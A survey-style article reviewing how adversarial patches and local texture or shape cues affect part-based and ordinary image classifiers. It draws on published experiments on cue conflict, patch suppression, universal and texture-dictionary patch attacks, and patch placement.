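# Robustness of part-based image classifiers to adversarial patches and local texture cues

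## How part-based classifiers work and how a patch could mislead them

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "boat" or "car", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn to map pixels to labels from large collections of labelled photographs, and their training doesn't require them to recognise parts such as wheels or sails. A part-based classifier first detects or matches parts of the object and gives each part a score (the part evidence). An aggregation rule then combines these into one score per class. The rule may be a sum, a maximum, a vote or a model of the parts' arrangement. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

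Because parts are smaller than objects, a small patch could imitate one. If a wheel detector responds to a wheel-sized sticker, the classifier could label a picture "car" when there is no car in it. A texture cue, meaning a repeated surface pattern or fine local variation that counts as evidence for a class, such as tyre tread or fur, could cause the same error. However, a classifier that needs several parts in a sensible arrangement should be harder to fool than one that reacts to a single striking detail. How vulnerable a given model is depends on how it finds its parts and combines them.

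### Recognition from parts

The idea owes much to a psychological theory of human vision. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people split the image of an object at its deep concavities and match each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which he called geons. On his account, two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough for quick recognition, even when something hides part of the object. The arrangement matters because the same geons can form different objects. For example, a cylinder with an arc on its side is a cup, but with the arc over its top it is a pail. Colour and texture play a secondary role in the theory, except for materials without fixed boundaries, such as sand, and some objects, such as hairbrushes. A part-based classifier is not necessarily as robust as human vision, and if it can recognise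 an object from two or three parts, two or three fake parts may be enough to mislead it.

Computer vision had part models long before deep learning. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, built the best-known kind, the deformable part model, on an older framework of parts joined by imaginary springs, which Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace to the 1970s. A coarse "root" template covers the whole object, and smaller templates at twice the resolution cover its parts. For a face, the root might capture the outline while the part templates capture eyes, nose and mouth. The score of a candidate object is

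score = root response + sum over parts of (part response − displacement cost) + constant,

where a response measures how well the image matches a template at a given place, and the displacement cost is a quadratic function of the part's distance from its expected position. For every root position the program picks the placement of each part that gives the highest value. The training images carry only a box around each object, so the algorithm has to infer for itself where the parts are.

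### Five designs

Part models of this kind fell out of use because they were less accurate than deep networks, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. Most later designs build on a convolutional network, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers that describes one region.

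In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) combined a part segmenter with a small classifier. The segmenter labels every pixel with a category such as head, wing or background. The classifier receives only this map of parts, not the photograph, and uses the parts' location and size as well as their presence. Li and colleagues' model, ROCK, also starts with a segmenter but replaces the small classifier with hand-written rules, for example that a bird's torso should connect with its head and legs.

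Segmenters need training images on which people have outlined the parts, and for years these were scarce. Sitawarin and colleagues, for example, could test on only 11 broad categories of one such collection. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since provided outlines for 100 images in each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection for this research. The work took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours.

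A compositional model learns parts without needing anyone to outline them in the training images. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) grouped a network's feature vectors into clusters that resemble parts, and learned where each cluster should appear for each class, such as where a car's tyres belong. They also learned a separate "occluder" model from images without the target objects, which lets the classifier treat any position in an image as showing something in front of the object.

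*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototype network ProtoPNet. A prototype is a learned feature vector tied to a region of a training image. The network compares each prototype with every region of a new image. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes how only the score for the closest match goes to the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the scores. The appeal was interpretability rather than defence, because a person can inspect which prototypes produced a label.

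In a classifier that sums local votes, each feature vector produces a score for every class, and the network adds or averages these scores over the image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) builds its defence on networks of this kind in which each vote depends on a small square of the image, for instance 17 by 17 pixels. These squares are not named as parts, but one that shows a piece of wheel rim can serve as a part.

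The last design is an ordinary network trained only on whole-image labels. Kortylewski and colleagues found clusters in the features of three standard networks that corresponded to the top of a bicycle wheel, the side of a school bus and the upright tail fin of an aircraft. An ordinary network is part-based only in a loose sense, since nothing forces the label it predicts to depend on these clusters.

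### Patches and attackers

An adversarial patch is a visible, confined region of an image whose content an attacker chooses in order to cause a wrong label. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a printable sticker in *Adversarial Patch*. In the version that Xiang and colleagues study, the attacker may set the pixels of one connected region to any values and put that region anywhere, even over the object, but the rest of the image stays unchanged. A whole-image perturbation may change every pixel, but only slightly; Sitawarin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Much of the work on part segmenters uses whole-image perturbations. Its results may not hold for patches, because a model that withstands one kind of attack may still fail against the other.

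An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, is easier to carry out and harder to defend against than a targeted attack, which must produce a specific wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate which change to each pixel raises the wrong label's score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must either estimate those changes from repeated queries or develop the attack on a different model, in which case it may not work on the target.

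The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own training images and teach the model to classify the attacked versions correctly. Li and colleagues note in the ROCK paper that this method generalises poorly to unknown attacks. Training against whole-image perturbations therefore gives no assurance against patches.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. ROCK illustrates why such attacks are needed. Its rule-based second stage has no gradient, the slope that most white-box attacks follow, so a standard attack cannot run on it directly, whether or not the model is robust. The ROCK team therefore wrote five adaptive attacks. Even so, the 2026 paper on *PartImageNet++*, which shares its lead author with ROCK, cautions that this stage could have led to an overestimate of the model's robustness.

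The receptive field of a feature is the region of the input image that can affect it, so its size determines how far a patch's influence extends. Xiang and colleagues put the receptive field of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, at 483 by 483 pixels, which is wider than the images the network usually receives. A patch in one corner can therefore influence features that describe the middle of the picture, although its influence weakens with distance from the centre of each field. With a field of 17 by 17 pixels, the same patch affects only nearby features.

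### Three ways to corrupt part evidence

An attacker can counterfeit a part, cover a real part, or make the model misname a real part.

Counterfeiting adds evidence for a class whose object is absent. The patch may contain a picture of a wheel, or a pattern that the detector scores as a wheel even though no person would see one. The evidence for the true object remains, so the false evidence has to outweigh it.

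A blank square is enough for a patch that works by covering part of the object. Covering removes evidence for the right class but adds none for a particular wrong one, so on its own it suits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. Kortylewski and colleagues designed their occluder model for natural occlusion, after finding that ordinary networks still did poorly on partly hidden objects even when trained on many of them.

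In misnaming, the model still detects a part but labels it as a different one. Sitawarin and colleagues saw this in an adversarially trained segmenter. In successful whole-image attacks, the segmenter gave most foreground pixels the wrong part name but still outlined each part correctly and separated it from the background. They illustrate the pattern with ten randomly chosen images and suspect that these stable outlines explain some of the model's robustness. Misnaming is efficient for an attacker because it removes evidence for the right class and adds evidence for the wrong one at the same time. A patch can cause the model to misname a part it does not touch only if the receptive field at that part extends to the patch.

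### An invented example: the boat and the car

The numbers in this example are invented. A part-based classifier adds up the evidence for each class. In a photograph of a sailing boat, it finds a hull (1.0) and a sail (0.8), so the boat evidence is 1.8. The cabin windows look faintly like those of a car, which gives car evidence of 0.2. The attacker wants the label "car".

| Aggregation rule | Effect of the patch | Boat | Car | Label |
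|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, no cap | Adds 3 to the wheel score | 1.8 | 3.2 | Car |
| Sum, each part capped at 1 | Counterfeits one wheel | 1.8 | 1.2 | Boat |
| Sum, each part capped at 1 | Counterfeits two wheels | 1.8 | 2.2 | Car |
| Sum, each part capped at 1 | Counterfeits one wheel and covers the sail | 1.0 | 1.2 | Car |
| Sum, each part capped at 1 | Makes the model take the hull for a car body | 0.8 | 1.2 | Car |
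| Capped sum plus arrangement check | Counterfeits two wheels in the sky | 1.8 | 0.2 | Boat |
| Capped sum plus arrangement check | Counterfeits two wheels where a car's would be | 1.8 | 2.2 | Car |

Without a cap on part scores, one detector with an extreme score outweighs all the parts of a complete boat. With the cap, an attacker needs two fake wheels, provided that the model counts front and rear wheels separately. One fake wheel is still enough if the patch also covers the sail. The arrangement check rejects only wheels in impossible places, so a fake wheel in a plausible place passes.

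The example raises two questions. The first is how easily a detector fires when its part is absent. The table is based on the assumption that the patch can make a wheel detector fire. A detector that rarely fired without a wheel would protect the boat from misclassification under any of these rules. Designers have long tried to suppress such false alarms. Felzenszwalb and colleagues searched background images for places where their detector responded wrongly and added them to the training data. This addresses accidental false alarms, but an attacker can optimise a pattern that occurs in no background photograph.

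In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested well-known segmentation models that their developers had presented as robust, using new attacks together with the strongest existing ones. They found most of the leading models far more sensitive than earlier reports had suggested. The attacks were tiny perturbations rather than patches, and the models were not part-based classifiers, but the result is still a reason to distrust a part segmenter that has been tested only against weak attacks.

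How far one detector can move the decision depends partly on whether its vote is capped. Xiang and colleagues tested the uncapped case by attacking ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch that filled 3% of the image. Before the attack, 59.9% of the local votes were wrong, yet averaging them still gives a useful classifier. The patch raised that share to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final labels were wrong. The number of corrupted votes explains only part of this. The patch also produced extremely large scores for the wrong class, and a few such scores can dominate an average. If the receptive field is small and the rule limits each vote, one can calculate the maximum possible damage, as the section on mathematical limits explains.

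The other designs limit the influence of a single detector in different ways. One version of the segmenter of Sitawarin and colleagues converts the part scores at each pixel into numbers between 0 and 1 so that a few manipulated pixels cannot outweigh the rest. This limits the influence of each pixel but not of the whole patch, because the segmenter contains a ResNet-50, and a patch may therefore alter the part labels of many pixels beyond its own edge. In the compositional model, each position contributes either its match to the class or the occluder score, whichever is higher. The occluder score is the same for all classes, so a region that looks like clutter favours none of them. To favour a class, a counterfeit part has to resemble the expected part more than it resembles clutter. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, so one well-made region can set that prototype's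 score however poorly the rest of the image matches.

Arrangement checks vary in strictness too. The deformable part model penalizes a misplaced part but does not exclude it, so a strong enough response can outweigh a bad position. ROCK's rules test whether two named parts touch. A fake bird's head must therefore touch a region that the segmenter labels as a bird's torso, but it can be at either end of the torso.

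## Altered-image experiments on texture, local shape and arrangement

Researchers can study a classifier without attacking it by altering photographs so that one kind of information disappears or contradicts another, then recording how the classifier's labels change. Most of the networks tested this way are ordinary image classifiers, but the results still matter for part-based classifiers because most of those contain a network of the same kind.

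### The cue-conflict test

According to a common account, convolutional networks combine edges into shapes such as wheels and car windows, and then combine these into objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this account against the idea that networks mainly recognise textures. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

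The researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts a new picture until a neural network's features match the layout of a "content" image and the overall statistics of a "style" image, meaning which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. The content images were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. The style images were 48 textures, three per category. For animals, these were mostly patches of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so the researchers used pictures of many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side.

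Ten people and four networks from 2012 to 2015 then classified 1,280 combined images. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

where a shape answer names the category of the content image and a texture answer names that of the style image. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, but only 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Answers that matched neither cue dropped out of the calculation, and the researchers noted that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for people and networks alike. In a control experiment they skipped style transfer and simply filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another. The networks' preference for texture was weaker there.

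To test whether the preference came from the networks' design or their training, the same team created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, which points to the training data as the main cause. It was also more robust than the ordinary version to most of the distortions tested, such as noise and changes of contrast, though not to blur. Random distortions are a much weaker test than an attack, and the section on optimised patches and textures covers a texture attack on a shape-trained network.

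### BagNets and recognition without arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) measured how well a classifier performs when it uses only small patches of an image and ignores their positions. Its model, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with many of the 3×3 convolutions replaced by 1×1 convolutions. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels on each side, depending on the version. The images are 224 by 224 pixels, so even the largest receptive field covers only about 2% of the image.

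BagNet averages local votes, so shuffling the squares would leave its class scores unchanged. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a classifier more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Even so, BagNets do well on ImageNet. With 33-pixel squares, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. Squares of 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues measured slightly lower figures for the same networks and then trained them on Stylized-ImageNet, where local texture is no help:

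| Network | Region behind each local score | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Local evidence is therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, and training on them does little to make a network learn more. The last column shows that ResNet-50 can use information from distant parts of an image when its training data require it.

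BagNets also make it easy to see which details count as evidence for a class. The evidence for a tench, a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer, and text on T-shirts for a book jacket. Some of these errors occur in ordinary networks too. Brendel and Bethge show a photograph labelled "miniskirt" that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified, and they attribute the answer "book jacket" to its prominent lettering, which was not designed to fool a classifier.

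It is less clear how far ordinary networks work like BagNets. VGG-16 comes close, since its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when the researchers scrambled images with an algorithm that keeps local statistics but destroys the overall layout. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so they also masked separate regions of an image, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking regions together equals the sum of their individual effects if they are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for regions more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant regions in more complicated ways. BagNets therefore show how well a network can classify images without using the arrangement of their parts, but they don't show that a ResNet-50 ignores arrangement.

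Brendel and Bethge replaced each local score in BagNet-33 with a yes or no, depending on whether it passed a threshold. With well-chosen thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of its original level. A designer can therefore use an aggregation rule that stops a single extreme score from deciding the label, with little loss of accuracy. The section on mathematical limits describes BagNet-based guarantees against patches.

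### The challenge from suppression experiments

The claim of a texture bias went largely unquestioned for several years. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The supposed textures also contained colour and local shape, including contours and pieces of silhouettes.
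- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that pools local evidence over the whole image would favour the texture class for that reason alone.
- The icons on which people clicked showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The point about local shape matters most for part-based classifiers. An image of many bottles contains necks and labels, so a network that classifies it as "bottle" may be responding to parts. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture broadly enough to include repeated objects.

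Burgert and colleagues also argued that preference and reliance are different things. A cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if the network hardly needs it to classify normal photographs. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using two transformations for each kind:

| Information suppressed | Transformation | Effect on the image |
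|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch Shuffle | Cuts the image into square tiles and puts them in random order |
| Shape | Patch Rotation | Turns each tile but leaves it in its place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces but largely keeps strong edges |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths the whole image, edges included |
| Colour | Greyscale | Removes colour |
| Colour | Channel Shuffle | Mixes up the red, green and blue channels |

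The comparison with people used Patch Shuffle, the bilateral filter and greyscale. A 3 by 3 grid was meant to suppress global shape, since its tiles are about 75 pixels wide and can hold whole parts. A 6 by 6 grid was meant to suppress local shape, because its tiles are about 37 pixels wide and cut through many parts. Twenty participants classified 50 images from each of 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of any image, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of written names instead of icons.

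The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the first but uses a newer training recipe, which alters the training images in more varied ways and trains for longer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let distant patches influence each other from the first layers on. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts.

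| Classifier | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
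| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. People also lost the most accuracy when the tiles were small, though far less than the standard ResNet-50 did. Better training alone closed much of that gap, and CLIP came closest to people. A newer network isn't necessarily closer, as EfficientNet shows.

The choice of test images probably affected the size of these differences, because most were images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Without this selection, accuracy fell further across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. The order stayed the same in 88% of classes, with exceptions such as zebra, corn and spider's web.

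Shuffling also adds false edges where tiles meet. As a control, the team drew the borders of an 8 by 8 shuffled grid over unshuffled images. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% with real shuffling, so false edges account for a good part of the loss, but not all.

A harder problem is that the transformations differ in strength. By the team's own measure, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A transformation that removes more of the useful information will lower accuracy more, whichever cue the network relies on most.

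### Replies in 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, took up this problem. They looked for a common scale on which to compare the damage that different transformations do. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories:

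separability = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − (separability of altered images / separability of originals)

When the images were equally damaged, suppressing texture reduced accuracy more than suppressing shape did in all five convolutional networks the team tested. Burgert and colleagues had found the opposite.

However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations, replacing shuffling with a smooth warping of the image and, for texture, the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur. At their example settings, before any matching for damage, four of the five networks already lost more from blur than from warping, so the choice of transformations may explain much of the reversal. Blur also weakens the fine contours of parts, and in their measurements it reduced the agreement between the edges of the altered and original images to 57%. A network that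 depends on the rim of a wheel would therefore perform worse under blur even if it didn't use tyre texture. Jiang and colleagues say that their method doesn't isolate shape and texture perfectly.

They also found a weakness in the shape measures that Burgert and colleagues used for validation. Moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the scores, even though the object remains recognisable. A low score may therefore mean only that intact parts have moved.

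In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further faults in the original test. People often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image showed. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual scoring also considers only a short list of categories. When networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Shape bias doesn't reflect such low accuracy because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

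Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source images from 20 categories. People recognise half of the categories mainly by shape, such as clocks, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The benchmark presents each cue in as pure a form as possible and records how highly the network ranks the correct label among all its classes. A standard ResNet-50 showed almost no texture preference on this test, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This agrees with Burgert and colleagues' findings, although Kim and colleagues fault that study for not fully accounting for fine texture. The two scores conflict less directly than they appear to, because REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue when the other is largely absent, while cue-conflict images test which cue it follows when both are present.

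Adversarial training makes networks appear much more biased towards shape on cue-conflict images, but on REFINED-BIAS their preference doesn't change significantly, and they use neither cue more than before. A higher shape bias after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise objects by their shape.

The dispute remains open, and researchers still use the cue-conflict images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean more towards shape on these images than traditional convolutional networks do, but that results vary widely between kinds of object. The experiments agree only that standard convolutional networks depend heavily on fine local detail. Whether that detail counts as texture or local shape depends largely on how the experimenters remove it.

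### Sensitivity to the arrangement of parts

For a part-based classifier, it matters at least as much whether a network detects misplaced parts. The 3 by 3 shuffle is a first test of this. ConvNeXt and the transformers in the table kept at least 93% of their accuracy when the large tiles were out of order. But people kept 97%, even though they can tell when parts are misplaced. A classifier may recognise a scrambled dog from its head alone, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it is insensitive to arrangement.

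In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled or rotated small patches of images, or covered the centre with patches from the edge, until people could hardly recognise most of the pictures. Vision transformers still classified them far better than chance and were often very confident. A transformer trained only on shuffled images reached 79.1% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs, about 5 percentage points below the usual version. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other artistic renderings, it scored 17 points lower, a loss of close to half of the usual version's accuracy. Arrangement adds little on photographs that resemble the training data, but much more when the familiar local details change.

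Qin and colleagues also tried to stop transformers from relying on such details by training them to assign equal probability to every class when the patches of an image were rotated. The gains were small. For one model, accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. These experiments didn't include adversarial patches.

Shuffling is a limited test of arrangement because the scrambled picture has no new correct label. A stricter test would use the same parts to form two different objects, like Biederman's cup and pail, and require the classifier to tell them apart. Some recent work focuses on global shape. According to Kim and colleagues, Wen and colleagues degraded it and measured how models responded, while Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual anagrams reveal hidden differences in holistic shape processing across vision models*, tested models on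 it with texture suppressed. Kim and colleagues consider each a partial solution because neither covers both how to build the cues and how to score the answers.

### Average reliance and exploitable cues

An attacker may succeed with a cue that has little effect on average accuracy. Fingers on a green background, for example, barely affect accuracy over 1,000 classes but may be enough to produce the label "tench". Suppression experiments remove evidence for the true object, whereas a counterfeit part adds evidence for another one. A ResNet-50 may keep 80% of its accuracy without much texture, because contours are enough to identify most objects, and still label a cat "elephant" when someone adds elephant skin to it. The results of Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues can therefore both be true of the same network.

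The cue-conflict test is closer to counterfeiting, but it spreads the false cue over the entire image, whereas the patch that defeated ResNet-50 in Xiang and colleagues' work covered only 3% of the image. The cue-conflict results do not show how small the area of elephant skin could be before the label returned to "cat", or whether a pattern optimised to mislead the classifier would work better than real skin.

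Relying on local shape doesn't make a classifier safe either. The tiles that reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 28% were small enough to cut through wheels and heads, so the network may have lost evidence about parts. A network that needs intact parts to recognise an object could also accept an intact fake part. A small patch can easily show the curve of a wheel but can't redraw the outline of a boat, so global shape should be harder to fake than local shape. The usual shape-bias score doesn't separate the two. Kim and colleagues found that networks' success with the shape cue in cue-conflict images correlated mainly with their ability to recognise edge drawings, and hardly with their ability to recognise silhouettes. The shape-versus-texture score of part segmenters, given in the section on attack tests, has the same ambiguity. A segmenter could score well because it recognises the contours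 of single parts, which a patch can imitate.

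## Optimised patches and textures against ordinary classifiers

Unlike the makers of cue-conflict images, an attacker usually controls only a small area of the picture, but can use a computer to optimise its contents. Most experiments with such optimised patches have attacked ordinary networks. These experiments are also relevant to part-based classifiers, partly because some of the patches resemble pieces of the object they imitate.

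### One patch for any photograph

Earlier attacks mostly altered one particular photograph. Brown and colleagues looked for a universal patch, meaning one that produces a chosen label on almost any photograph. Their algorithm rotates and resizes the patch at random, pastes it into a training photograph at a random place, and calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to make the target label more probable. It repeats this many times to approach the solution of

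best patch = the p that maximises E[ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here x is a photograph, l a location and t a transformation such as a rotation. A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph with the transformed patch placed at l, and E is the average over random choices of x, l and t. Averaging over photographs prevents the patch from relying on one background, and averaging over locations and transformations prepares it for scenes where the attacker doesn't control the camera. Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, a patch that fails completely in some situations scores badly even if it works perfectly in others.

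Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 photographs and published the success rates as curves. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises these curves as showing that, when the attacker had full access to the network, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases, and a disguised patch had to cover about 35%. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective at making the networks answer "toaster" than the patches optimised for that label.

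Brown and colleagues suggest that patches work because of how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. Karmon and colleagues questioned this explanation. They calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and in some images these lay almost entirely outside the patch. But they give just a few examples, and the pixels that would correct an error are only an indirect guide to what caused it.

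Their own patches covered 2% of the image. They made universal patches for 14 target classes and pasted them into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. When the patches used ordinary pixel values, the network gave the target label in 74.1% of cases, although it was at least 90% confident in only 28.3%. Most of this effect must come from false evidence in the patch, since a patch in the corner is unlikely to hide much of the main object.

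Many of these patches contained recognisable features such as fur or eyes, and some looked like a miniature version of the target. Success also depended on the target class. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch worked 98% of the time and the "volcano" patch 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive local structure are easier to imitate than those that depend on global structure. Fourteen classes are too few to establish this, but it is what one would expect if the patches work by imitating parts of the target object.

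### Textures from a dictionary

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, developed a black-box attack that takes its patches from a ready-made collection of textures. They fed training photographs of each ImageNet class into the network VGG-19, masked the regions that contributed little to the label, and summarised the network's responses in Gram matrices. Each entry of a Gram matrix is

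G(i, j) = sum over positions k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

where F(i, k) is the strength of feature i at position k. The entry is large if features i and j tend to be strong in the same places. Style transfer uses the same kind of statistic, which ignores where in the image the features occur.

The team combined Gram matrices from four layers of the network and grouped them into 30 clusters per class. They then made one texture image for each cluster by adjusting an image of random noise until its Gram matrices matched the cluster's average.

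A program that learns by trial and error attacks a photograph by choosing one of the target class's textures, which square to cut from it and where to paste that square. The program uses the attacked network's output scores to measure how well each attempt worked. If one square isn't enough, the program adds another, up to a fixed limit.

The table shows targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, with 1,000 photographs per row. The first row is an older method that searches at random for places to put plain grey rectangles.

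| Patch content | Photographs given the target label | Average area covered | Average queries per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey, random search | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Plain colour, learned search | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Texture, squares of 2% of the image | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Texture, squares of 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Texture, squares of 10% | 100.0% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

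Plain patches mostly cover evidence for the true object, while textured ones also add false evidence for the target. Covering evidence was enough in untargeted attacks, where plain coloured patches over 5.41% of the image reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero.

The attacks differed in patch shape and number as well as content, with the plain attack using three rectangles of any size and the textured one up to ten fixed squares. However, Yang and colleagues also ran the random search with the texture dictionary, which produced the target label in 99.8% of cases while covering 10.89% of the image. Random search with plain colours succeeded in only 24.8% of cases, despite covering 69.63%. The textures therefore account for most of the gain, and the learned search mainly reduces the number of queries.

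"Texture" may not be the right word for what the dictionary contains. A Gram matrix discards the layout of features but keeps the features themselves. Given VGG-19's standard layer sizes, a feature in the deepest of the four layers responds to a region about 84 pixels wide, which can hold an eye or a piece of wheel. The squares may therefore contain local shape as well as surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues raised the same objection to the cue-conflict images.

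Yang and colleagues also made patches by Brown and colleagues' method, using only VGG-19. These patches covered about 9% of the image and produced the target label in 98.2% of cases on VGG-19, but in no more than 1.7% on four other networks. PatchAttack's texture dictionary also came from VGG-19, and it worked on the same four networks. The comparison is uneven because PatchAttack tries thousands of variants on the target network for each photograph, whereas a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method stays the same once finished.

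### The test on a shape-trained network

Yang and colleagues found that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture doesn't predict the label, was still vulnerable to textured patches. This suggests that patches don't work mainly because networks prefer texture. Untargeted patches covering about 5% of the image reduced the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.5%. The same attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3% with about the same area.

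Plain patches have almost the same effect on an ordinary network, so the untargeted result alone is weak evidence about texture. The targeted attack is more informative because its patches must provide evidence for a specific wrong label. Using squares that each covered 4% of the image, it succeeded on every photograph with a total coverage of 10.31%, slightly more than the ordinary network required.

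One possible reason why training for shape didn't help is that shape bias is an average over images that weren't designed to fool the network. But PatchAttack searches thousands of combinations of texture and position, and succeeds if any one of them works.

The training pictures may also matter. Each picture in Stylized-ImageNet has a single style throughout, so the network gets no training in discounting a small region that contradicts the rest. Style transfer also preserves many contours, and a network trained on shape may rely more on local shapes, which the dictionary textures can contain.

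The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but an attack with textures built only from the shallowest layers, whose features are too small to show a part, would help. The network was vulnerable to small patches despite its high shape-bias score, and a part-based classifier with a high score may be too.

### Where the patch goes

Brown and colleagues averaged over positions, but an attacker can choose the best one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measures how much the position matters. It takes its patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), which optimised ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels against three networks at once. Kimhi and colleagues moved each patch across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels and recorded a ResNet-50's label at each position. They call the resulting dataset PatchMap.

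When placed at random, the patch made for the label "plate" caused an error on 39% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly. When the attacker could choose the position, it caused an error on 84%. For the "electric guitar" patch, the figures were 32% and 94%. Even at 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, about 70% of photographs had at least one position where a patch changed the label.

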